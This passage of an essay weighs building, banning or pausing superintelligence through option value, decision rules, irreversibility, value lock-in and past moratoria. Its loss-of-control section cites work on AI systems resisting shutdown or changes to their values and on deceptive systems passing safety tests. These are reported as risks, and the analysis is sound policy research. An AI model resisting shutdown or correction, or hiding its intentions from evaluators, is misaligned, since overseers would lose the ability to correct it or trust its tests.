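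If building now has a 60 per cent chance of success, a hurried build has a 40 per cent chance and is worth 40. The pause is then worth

0.58 × 76 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 60.1

compared with 60 for building now. The possible failures have used up nearly all of the 16 points. The risks of permanence and of lapse take 7.2 each, and the other catastrophe takes 1.5. One more percentage point on the chance of permanence would tip the balance towards building, so this is a tie for all practical purposes.

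At a 40 per cent chance of success, the pause is worth about 50.5, compared with 40 for either commitment. Even if the pause were 37 per cent likely to become permanent and 37 per cent likely to lapse, it would be about as good as committing.

| Chance that building goes well | Build now | Permanent ban | Pause that never fails | Quasi-option value | Pause that can fail | Best course if the pause can fail |
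|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 31.2 | Ban |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 46 | 6 | 36.0 | Ban |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 58 | 18 | 45.6 | Pause |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | 64 | 24 | 50.5 | Pause |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 76 | 16 | 60.1 | Pause, barely |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 88 | 8 | 69.7 | Build |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 79.3 | Build |

With these failure rates, the pause is best when the chance of success is between about 18 and 60 per cent. Below that range the planner should ban superintelligence for good, and above it she should build. The calculation slightly undervalues the pause, by less than one point, because dangers such as nuclear war are presumably part of the reason a future without superintelligence is worth only 40, and the 2 per cent counts some of that danger again.

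News as good as this is also unlikely. With the test that is right 80 per cent of the time, the value of the pause falls to about 54 if the chance of success is 60 per cent, which is clearly worse than building. If the chance is 40 per cent, the pause is worth about 45 and still beats both commitments. So the case for a pause is fairly robust for someone close to undecided, but weakens quickly for someone who leans towards building.

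The two failures also affect planners differently. A planner who would otherwise ban superintelligence loses only if the pause lapses, since a permanent pause gives her the 40 she would have chosen anyway. A planner who would otherwise build it loses from either failure. This may be why Bostrom worries so much about a moratorium that never ends, while supporters of a long prohibition put most of their effort into verification.

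### Choosing without agreed probabilities

So far the planner has had a value for p. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, describes many climate tipping points as cases of Knightian uncertainty, in which prior probabilities are difficult to assign at all. They seem at least as difficult to assign for superintelligence, and people who do assign them disagree widely. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require prior probabilities.

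Maximin compares the worst result of each course and selects the course whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret looks at how far each course falls short of the best that the planner could have done, had she known the truth. It selects the course whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose that the pause never fails and always ends in perfect news, but costs 5 whatever happens:

| | Building would go well | Building would go badly | Worst result | Largest regret |
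|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Pause | 95 | 35 | 35 | 5 |

A planner who follows maximin chooses the ban, because the pause could leave her with 35. She would do so even if the pause lost her only one point, or if a good superintelligence were worth a million. Critics of the rule usually object to this indifference to the good case. A planner who follows minimax regret chooses the pause, because her regret would be at most the 5 points it loses her, compared with up to 40 for building and 60 for the ban.

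This changes if the pause might fail. Without probabilities, the planner has to consider everything that might go wrong with the pause, however unlikely. It could lapse into a hurried build that ends in catastrophe, which would leave her with −5 once the loss from pausing is included. Maximin still favours the ban. But if building now would have gone well, her regret would be 105 after such a lapse, and 65 if the pause merely became permanent. The largest regret from building is still 40, so minimax regret now favours building at once, even if the pause has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

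That advice also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If it counted as −100 rather than 0, as it might on an impersonal view, the largest regret from building would be 140. The largest regret from the ban would still be 60, so the rule would favour the ban.

It seems foolish to let a one-in-a-million failure decide the matter. A compromise is to use probabilities where people have some basis for them. Governments might roughly agree on how often treaties lapse or become permanent, even if they can't agree on how a machine that doesn't exist would behave. With the failure rates from the previous example and the cost of 5, the pause is worth about 74 on average if building would go well and 26 if it would go badly. Its largest regret is then about 26, so minimax regret favours the pause again, and does so until permanence and lapse are each about 35 per cent likely. Maximin favours the ban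 throughout.

Maximin favors the ban only on the assumption that the ban can't fail. If the ban could break down and let someone build a dangerous system in secret, its worst result would also be 0, and maximin would no longer rank it above building. Carlsmith's doubt that any real restraint could last forever therefore weakens the maximin case for a permanent ban.

### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is the popular version of this reasoning. In its strong form, it holds that governments should avoid any course that might do serious harm, even if the harm is unproven. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that this principle is paralysing. A government that forbids nuclear power may get more coal smoke, and one that holds back a new drug may leave patients to die. Since every option carries risks, the principle forbids them all,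 including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

His objection applies well to superintelligence. Building it might kill everyone, and renouncing it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured. A pause has both dangers, since it might lapse or become permanent, and people would go on dying while it lasted. The strong principle forbids all three if it is applied evenly.

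One reply is that the paralysis comes from treating precaution as an absolute prohibition. Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules, and they always recommend something because they compare the options with one another. But they recommend different things, so someone who says that governments should "err on the side of caution" still has to say whether she means avoiding the worst outcome or the worst mistake.

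Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and he was willing to consider maximin for them. In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he also accepted that it can be worth paying to preserve flexibility, but noted that precautions may involve irreversible losses of their own. These ideas give some direction when only one side of a choice is catastrophic or irreversible, but less when both sides are.

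Defenders of restraint can answer that extinction is still worse than going without a benefit. This reply is strong on an impersonal view but weaker on a person-affecting view, where the comparison depends on how many years of life each course gives people alive today.

A different reply is to apply precaution to irreversibility itself. Building and banning both close off the alternative on purpose, while a pause does so only by accident. A planner who wants to avoid irreversible steps therefore has a reason to prefer the pause and isn't paralysed. But this reason weakens the more likely the pause is to become permanent or lapse, since either would lead more slowly to the same irreversible outcomes.

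*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) offers an economic interpretation of the precautionary principle by examining when the prospect of better science justifies caution about a good whose consumption may cause damage later. As Narain and colleagues summarise the result for small risks, the answer depends on risk aversion and on prudence, meaning how much more a person saves when the future becomes more uncertain. If prudence is more than twice risk aversion, expected scientific progress is a reason to consume less of the good now, and if it is less than twice, a reason to consume more. Narain and colleagues object that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner who doesn't meet it may still have good reason to hold back.

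## Whether building superintelligence could be undone

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that building superintelligence could not be undone. This could be true in several ways. Humanity might die out, or survive but lose control over its future. One group might fix its power or values in place for good. The know-how and files needed to run such systems might spread too widely to be recovered. Some of these outcomes would be much harder to reverse than others, and a superintelligence could cause one without the rest.

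### Extinction

Nobody could reverse human extinction, because nobody would be left to try. A surviving machine might conceivably grow new humans from genetic records, but they would be different people.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that human extinction would not necessarily end civilisation for good. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If no species did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. On those figures, human extinction would have only about a one-in-four chance of leaving the region empty. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as human civilisation would therefore value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less.

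The possibility that another species would evolve a civilisation after human extinction is little comfort in the case of superintelligence. MacAskill expects that an AI that killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, and that might leave no room for another species to evolve one. On a person-affecting view, a replacement civilisation would not benefit the people who died.

### Loss of control

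*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, AI can cause enough disruption that people lose control without any machine gaining it. Control also comes in levels, so a government that can't trust its tax software may still be running the country. To regain control, people would need to be able to choose and revise their goals, and to observe, decide and act in time. They would also need subordinates, human or machine, whose goals fit theirs, and enough capacity to overcome whatever gets in their way, which is the obvious problem against a hostile superintelligence.

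People could recover from some losses of control over AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "bounded" for events that do great damage but that people could ultimately contain, though containment would plausibly require large sacrifices. One example is an AI that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other. The survivors would still have most of the choices they had before, although the deaths could not be undone.

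The obvious way to undo a superintelligence is to switch it off, but many goals would give it a reason to prevent this, because a system that is off can't pursue them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that by the time people recognise the danger, it may be too late to stop the system from blocking its own shutdown. He explores designing an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it were too weak to shut itself down, it would work on the task its makers had set. If it became capable enough, it would presumably switch itself off, though its makers would have to ensure that it didn't do so by blowing up the world. This design would limit the planner's losses, but only if every developer used it and it worked the first time.

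*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers some evidence about how AI systems respond to the prospect of being changed. It recorded which of two outcomes a language model preferred, then measured how the model ranked futures in which that preference had flipped. Larger models were less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values. The paper did not find that the models actively resisted such changes, and stated preferences are weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Still, the trend is a bad sign for anyone who plans to build superintelligence first and correct mistakes later.

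People might also keep the ability to switch a superintelligence off but never use it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Any government could shut down its electricity grid, but none regards that as a real option. If a superintelligence ran the farms and hospitals, switching it off might kill millions of people even if it did not resist. To keep shutdown a real option, people would have to maintain the older systems, and the skills to run them, for as long as they used the new one.

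### Lock-in of power or values

One group could make its values permanent even if its superintelligence did exactly what it was told. The best-known version of this argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The paper calls a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of possibilities remains likely afterwards.

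In the past, rulers died, their successors had different values, and institutions drifted. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI could remove these sources of change. As MacAskill retells the argument in the Forethought essay, a dominant power could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement, for example by designing all police and military robots to obey the constitution.
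3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that working versions, which keep learning, still have the original goals.

The third step relies on error correction. Computers can store data with enough redundancy to detect and repair damage, so the thousandth copy can be identical to the first. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution.

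However, an exact copy of a file doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the new situations that advanced AI creates. The paper is about alignment, but the point also applies to a constitution meant to last ten thousand years. Shulman accepts that error correction doesn't cover every change that might come from learning. Error correction does keep the original program available to judge later versions, though the original might judge an unfamiliar case badly. The founders may therefore not get the future they wanted, but their subjects would be no freer, since an AGI can enforce a badly fitting constitution too.

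The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, objects more broadly to the idea of value lock-in. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members but often change their values, and that software "rots" even though it can in principle last for ever. Hanson also doubts that one power could take over the world unless a single AI rapidly outgrew everyone else, which he thinks unlikely. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

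The comparison with firms seems weaker to me than the doubt about a takeover would seem to most readers of this debate, because a firm can't bring back a dead founder to ask what he meant.

The doubt about a takeover is harder to answer, though MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a world ruler. Countries could bind themselves through treaties that AGI enforces, or defending a country could become so much easier than attacking one that borders stop moving.

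MacAskill also argues that history could settle into a lasting state even though it has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball settles in one slot after an unpredictable spin. A regime would not need permanent means of control at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use those years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that the loyalty of AI supporters would be much easier to guarantee than that of human ones.

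Rulers in this position could still change their minds and reverse the arrangement, but anyone else would need their consent or the strength to defeat them. The argument gives good reason to think lock-in is possible, but is much less informative about how likely it is.

### The spread of knowledge and weights

A model's weights fit in a file, and its makers can't recall copies they don't know about. Knowledge of how to train the model is also hard to withdraw, though perhaps not impossible. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit skill, which people learn by working alongside experienced designers. They thought that if design work stopped for long enough, the world might in a sense uninvent the bomb.

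AI researchers also have tacit skills, which could be lost during a long prohibition. But a superintelligence would have the skills needed to build another, so a single surviving copy could restore them. To reverse the spread of its weights, governments would have to destroy every copy or control every computer able to run one. The second approach is more realistic because large collections of chips are easier to find than files, but it gets harder as computing becomes cheaper. Even if the spread harmed no one by itself, it would remove the ability to stop reliably later.

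### When finality is a loss

A superintelligence that cured ageing and prevented wars might be as permanent as one that killed everyone. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. A physicist can call the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible without implying that it is bad, whereas a doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible does imply that. Showing that superintelligence would be irreversible in the physicist's sense is therefore not enough to show that it would be bad.

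Sunstein (2008) similarly argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that an irreversible change justifies special precautions only if it is for the worse and reasonably large. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't justify them. People sometimes even pay to give up flexibility, and Ulysses gave up his when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. A lasting guarantee against nuclear war would be better if it were hard to revoke.

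In the base example, all the quasi-option value came from cases where building went badly. But a good outcome can also involve a loss if it prevents a better one. Suppose that a superintelligence built now would be worth 100 if it went well, while one built after long preparation would be worth 130, and that nobody could improve the early version afterwards. With a 60 per cent chance of success, waiting for perfect news is worth 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 40 = 94. Building now is still worth 60, so the advantage of waiting rises from 16 to 34. If people could upgrade the early version to the better one without any loss, the extra 18 would disappear.

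This reasoning uses what Sunstein calls the option-value conception of irreversibility. His other conception concerns qualitatively distinctive things, such as a species or a friendship, that nothing else can really replace. Human self-government may be one of them. A world in which a benevolent machine made every important decision might be healthy and rich but lack something that health and wealth could not replace. The invented scores of 100, 40 and 0 hide this because they put everything on one scale.

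Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts a loss as irreparable if people can do something to restore what they had, but not enough. Growing new humans from genetic records would be an example. Yet he doesn't treat distinctive goods as infinitely valuable, and each person who dies waiting for a cure is also irreplaceable. So this definition helps describe the stakes, but doesn't favour any of the three courses.

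### Would the same argument have delayed the industrial revolution?

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, objects that every action is in a sense irreversible and that large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones. The argument from option value then seems to reduce to a rule that people should delay large changes. Barnett says that if earlier generations had followed that rule, they would have held back all kinds of material, social and moral progress, including the industrial revolution.

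Sunstein accepts that any act is irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. Someone who plays tennis instead of working, for example, can never get the afternoon back. One could answer Barnett that the industrial revolution's success is clear only in hindsight, and that caution might have been reasonable at the time. But this answer concedes a lot, since a delay would have prolonged poverty and child mortality for millions of people.

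A better reply is that irreversibility alone gives no reason to wait. In the model, news has no value if even the bad outcome of building is better than never building, and a planner in 1760 could plausibly have believed this of steam engines and cotton mills. She also had no research programme from which she could have learned how industrialisation would turn out. People learned about its harms mostly by living with them, and could respond to many of them, for example with laws on factory hours and sewage. Carbon dioxide is an exception, but a pause in 1760 would hardly have revealed the problem. So under the model, she should have gone ahead.

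The comparison with the industrial revolution fails if superintelligence could cause extinction and safety research might provide useful evidence beforehand. But Barnett's objection still shows that irreversibility alone adds little to the argument. Someone who expects the dangers of AI to appear gradually, and people to correct them along the way, can accept everything in the model and still see superintelligence as another industrial revolution.

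### The last reversible step

In the model, the planner decides once whether to build. Real development takes many steps, and the world might lose the ability to turn back without anyone noticing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers AI systems that a developer uses internally and that can edit code, influence training and help monitor other systems. The conditions for losing meaningful human control can build up in this setting without any single dramatic failure. MacAskill's escape velocity similarly implies that a point of no return could come before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

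Momentum adds to the problem. Sunstein discusses an opinion by the American judge Stephen Breyer on projects that officials approve before studying their environmental effects. Breyer thought a late study might achieve little, because administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one that has barely started. An AI company is similarly less likely to abandon a model once it has trained it and has customers waiting.

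Suppose each step in AI development has a 5 per cent chance of making the building of superintelligence irreversible. A company that assumes it can always turn back will be right about any given step 19 times out of 20, but after ten steps there is a 40 per cent chance that it can no longer turn back. In the base example, where keeping the choice open is worth 16 points, the company will have lost 6.4 points on average without ever deciding to give up that choice.

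Going further may also teach people more, however, because they can test stronger systems. Suppose that a planner who pauses now gets the safety test that is right 80 per cent of the time, while one who takes five more steps first gets perfect news, provided she can still turn back. If she can't, she has in effect built superintelligence and takes her chances. With a 60 per cent chance of success, pausing now is worth 65.6. Pausing later is worth

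0.95⁵ × 76 + (1 − 0.95⁵) × 60 ≈ 72.4

so the later pause is better. It remains better until the chance that each step is final reaches about 19 per cent. For a planner who puts the chance of success at 40 per cent, the limit is about 10 per cent, because she has more to lose from an accidental commitment. This gives some support to Bostrom's preference for pausing late, when there is a real system to test.

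But the calculation needs a figure for the risk of each step. Before take-off, pilots work out the speed above which they can no longer stop on the runway, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI. A low limit on training, such as the one in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, leaves a wide margin for error, but it also gives up whatever people could have learned from systems between that limit and the point of no return.

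## Whether a ban could be undone

The argument for the pause also depends on an entrenched ban being irreversible. Unlike extinction, a ban would leave people alive who could repeal it. A ban would be final only if something kept later generations from lifting it, or from wanting to.

### What could make a ban last

The legal wording of a ban is the most visible obstacle to undoing it, and probably the weakest. The *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* has unlimited duration, but any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Amending the treaty is harder. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that an amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three original ones (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union). Under the same rule, a single government could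 stop the parties from relaxing a ban on superintelligence, but not from leaving it.

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law, for example, protects human dignity and the democratic order from amendment. But under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses once the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the old limits would bind its drafters. A constitutional ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness, and would bind only one country.

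A ban also creates groups that would lose from its repeal. Inspectors would lose their jobs, and companies that had built a business on weaker AI would face new competitors. Barnett, the critic who raised the comparison with the industrial revolution, expects people who fear losing their jobs to AI, or who like things as they are, to support a ban that others had proposed for safety. He also mentions American nuclear power, where building a new plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening their requirements. A government could likewise repeal a ban on superintelligence but keep licensing rules that nobody can satisfy.

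The loss of skills and factories could outlast the law. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers. If a treaty shut down that chain for fifty years, anyone who wanted superintelligence would first have to rebuild it. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in the 2000s, when it refurbished some old nuclear warheads and found that nobody remembered exactly how to make one of the materials, known as Fogbank. Engineers spent years relearning the process, but they succeeded. Losing the chip industry would make it slower and more expensive to resume development after a repeal, but it is unlikely to stop a rich society that still has the textbooks.

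A ban might last longest if people stopped wanting the technology. Barnett suggests that after centuries under a stable regime, people might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. They could still lift the ban, so it wouldn't be strictly irreversible, but the practical result would be the same as if they couldn't.

More worryingly, a government might use force to keep a ban that most of its citizens had turned against. Inspectors who can search any building for computers can also search the offices of people campaigning against the inspections.

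### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans, though the history is less tidy. The first group includes the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. The second includes the 1958 nuclear test moratorium and the limits on human cloning and germline editing (making genetic changes that children inherit). He also cites Germany's 2011 suspension of nuclear power.

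The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is the closest precedent for undoing a ban. On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers, in a letter in *Science*, to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. On 27 February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on how to resume. The people who ended the moratorium were largely those who wanted to do the experiments, which nobody had proved safe. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the five years of hearings, draft laws and attempted injunctions that followed the meeting.

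Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other biological agents, sometimes in ways that make them more dangerous. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when a new review framework was ready (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The reversal took more than three years, which is fairly slow. The pause was also incomplete, since the NIH's director said the agency had kept funding some of these experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

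After the earlier pause was lifted, President Trump ordered a new one in May 2025, to last until the government had written a safer and more enforceable policy, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House missed its 120-day deadline for writing the policy, according to Reason (2025), so the pause continued. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and has no end date, though officials must review it at least every four years. Research that is only potentially dangerous remains on hold until NIH has its own rules, according to the agency's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

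A pause that was supposed to last a few months overran and ended in a prohibition. Barnett couldn't have known this in 2023, but it supports his worry better than most of the examples he chose. However, the prohibition covers only research with federal funding, and a later administration could withdraw it.

The nuclear test moratorium had collapsed nearly two years before governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, so the treaty did not make it permanent. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The halt began that autumn and lasted beyond its year, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and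 1962.

The treaty has lasted, but it also demanded less. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it left underground tests legal, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government. Burr and Montford write that underground tests then became routine, while France and China ignored the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers could accept a ban that left them another way to develop weapons. A ban on superintelligence that still allowed powerful specialised AI might last for the same reason. Barnett could have cited the nine-month halt to American nuclear tests that Congress imposed in 1992 as an example of a pause that outlasted its original term. Presidents extended it, and it was still in force when Burr and Montford wrote in 2003.

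Limits on human cloning and germline editing have persisted, but many of them began as bans, so they offer little evidence about whether pauses become permanent. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, for example, prohibits deliberate changes to the genome of a person's descendants. In 2015 the United States Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use edited embryos, but it did so through a clause in the annual budget that lapses unless legislators renew it. Such bans don't always prevent the practice, and they can be revised. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. In 2015 the British Parliament voted to allow mitochondrial donation, which gives a child a small amount of inheritable DNA from a third person.

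Barnett is right that a three-month moratorium in Germany contributed to a full nuclear phase-out, but he leaves out that a 2002 law already provided for closing the country's reactors. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension for three months. That June, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The moratorium therefore returned Germany to a plan that had much support before the accident. A new majority could repeal the law, but the owners have been dismantling the plants, so each year of delay makes repeal less useful.

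These cases show that a pause can become a lasting prohibition, but not how often. Barnett picked well-known examples, and a moratorium that ended uneventfully after six months is unlikely to be well known. Even a random sample of this size would do little to establish the rate. In the earlier worked example, a planner who gave building a 60 per cent chance of success had no reason to wait once a pause was about 44 per cent likely to become permanent. Finding that two of five randomly chosen moratoria had become permanent would be only about 1.7 times as likely if the true rate were 44 per cent as it would be if the rate were 20 per cent.

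No moratorium in the sample has lasted long enough to count as permanent, since even the longest-lasting, the test ban treaty, is only 63 years old. Superintelligence would also be worth far more to anyone who broke a ban than a cloned baby or a reactor, and it might do far more harm, so there would be more pressure both to lift the ban and to keep it.

### Why a pause might never end

Barnett argues mainly from what lifting an AI pause would require, and less from precedent. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, passing a safety test proves little, because a deceptive system might pass too. Barnett concludes that companies required to prove their systems safe before release would not manage it in six months, and perhaps not for decades or even centuries. Governments would then extend the pause by default. The longer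 it lasted, the more they would also fear a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

He put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He used the term for legal restrictions, with no predictable end, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Such restrictions need not last forever, so his figure is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent ban.

The argument is convincing if governments demand proof, but they rarely do. They approve medicines that will harm some patients, and the biologists at Asilomar settled for laboratory precautions that matched each experiment's estimated risk. Governments could also lift an AI pause gradually, allowing particular kinds of system as experts became confident in them. Still, a superintelligence that turned out to be dangerous might be impossible to withdraw, unlike a medicine, so officials could reasonably demand much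 stronger evidence. That makes Barnett's outcome plausible even if nobody sets out to block the technology.

Bostrom lists a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" among the ways a moratorium could backfire. He adds that governments might keep extending a pause without ever declaring it permanent. One of his two explanations is that people discount the near future too steeply, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in a minute. Suppose that lifting a pause loses 10 points in the year it happens and gains 15 the year after, and that officials give anything in the future half weight. Lifting it today then seems worth −10 + ½(15) = −2.5, while lifting it next year seems worth ½(−10 + 15) = 2.5. So they plan to lift it next year, but when next year comes, the same calculation leads them to postpone it again.

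The other explanation does not require anyone to be inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may have good reason to wait a few decades for a safer system. After those decades, a new group is in charge and has the same reason to wait. The old and the sick would gain most from an earlier date, but they are never in charge.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, since rivals soon catch up with a company that pauses. He is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing, because tight global enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, because the lack of anywhere else to continue development makes a global agreement both the kind of pause most likely to hold and the kind most likely to become permanent.

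### Permanence and coercion

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any monitoring regime can last forever. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that a rogue actor might subvert the ban, and that research meant to make AI safer could end it sooner. They suspect that people studying today's models would learn enough to build far more efficient ones long before they learned enough to align them.

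Enforcement would get harder as computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10²⁴ computing operations cost about $1 million and might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. Scher and colleagues set their limit on training at the same number of operations, so a treaty might have to lower its limit as methods improved. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Barnett thinks that even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase in about a decade. Algorithms have improved faster still. By one estimate, the computing needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would offset the elevenfold increase in under three years.

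A ban would presumably slow both kinds of progress. But much of the progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and shared ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what researchers write and say to one another. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could maintain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades. He compares the problem with tax havens, which persist despite repeated international efforts against them because they enrich their host countries. A defector might gain far more from advanced AI.

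Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They think humanity could in theory stay at its present level of technology for ever, but guess that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". In an earlier essay on dangerous technologies, Bostrom imagined a form of such control in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and "freedom officers" decide whether to send the police.

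If this is right, a permanent ban would also tend to be the most harmful kind. Under mild enforcement, people could campaign against the ban, and some could break it. Enforcement harsh enough to prevent both would be a disaster in its own right, and its effects might outlast the ban. Barnett notes that decades after reunification, people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west, and he fears that a worldwide surveillance regime would leave distrust and corruption. He would accept a police state to prevent an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that one is.

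Most governments would probably let a pause fail before they made their citizens wear tags around their necks. This makes a permanent ban less likely, which is bad mainly for a planner who leans towards banning superintelligence.

A regime that really gave up superintelligence would lack AGI, the best tool for making itself permanent. In the lock-in scenario that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, an AGI enforces the regime's rules. Human officials with weaker software would enforce a ban, and officials retire, take bribes and change their minds. They could secretly keep an AGI for their own use, but that would give one group a monopoly on the technology, which is probably worse than a ban.

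A ban seems less final than extinction, but how much less depends on the time scale. Suppose a ban has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, through repeal or collapse. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, but almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. On an impersonal view, such a ban only delays superintelligence, but it is quite likely to last for the rest of the life of someone who is fifty when it begins.

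### When a lasting ban would be an existential catastrophe

Existential risk, as philosophers define it, includes more than extinction. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. One form is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productive capacity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This definition covers civilisations that survive but can't escape a bad future, even one that their own members want.

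A ban on superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and deprived humanity of most of what it could otherwise have achieved. A ban that ended after 10,000 years would not be permanent, even though hundreds of generations would have lived under it. Barnett thinks a stable world regime might go too far and block advanced AI permanently, until some outside shock killed everyone. He doesn't find this particularly plausible, but considers it a strange risk to take for people whose main concern is humanity's long-term future.

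The second condition depends on what else the ban forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that humanity must either race ahead with AI or fade out on a single planet, because they think biotechnology could make people intelligent enough to find a safer route. If people could reach technological maturity this way, a ban on superintelligent machines alone would not be permanent stagnation. But a narrow ban would be hard to keep forever, since people much cleverer than today's inspectors might get around it or persuade everyone to repeal it. A regime determined to make its ban permanent would therefore have a motive to forbid human enhancement too, which would make the case for calling it stagnation much stronger.

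Some people would welcome even that. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as H.F. described a world in which humans remain the dominant intelligence for more than 10,000 years, never develop AGI or radical life extension, and die within about a century of birth. H.F. asked why people couldn't simply accept the human condition as it was before anyone took such technologies seriously, and said that most of the effective altruists they had talked to found this future undesirable. In January 2024 H.F. added that they no longer thought permanently stalling technological progress was realistic, but this doesn't address whether such a future would be desirable.

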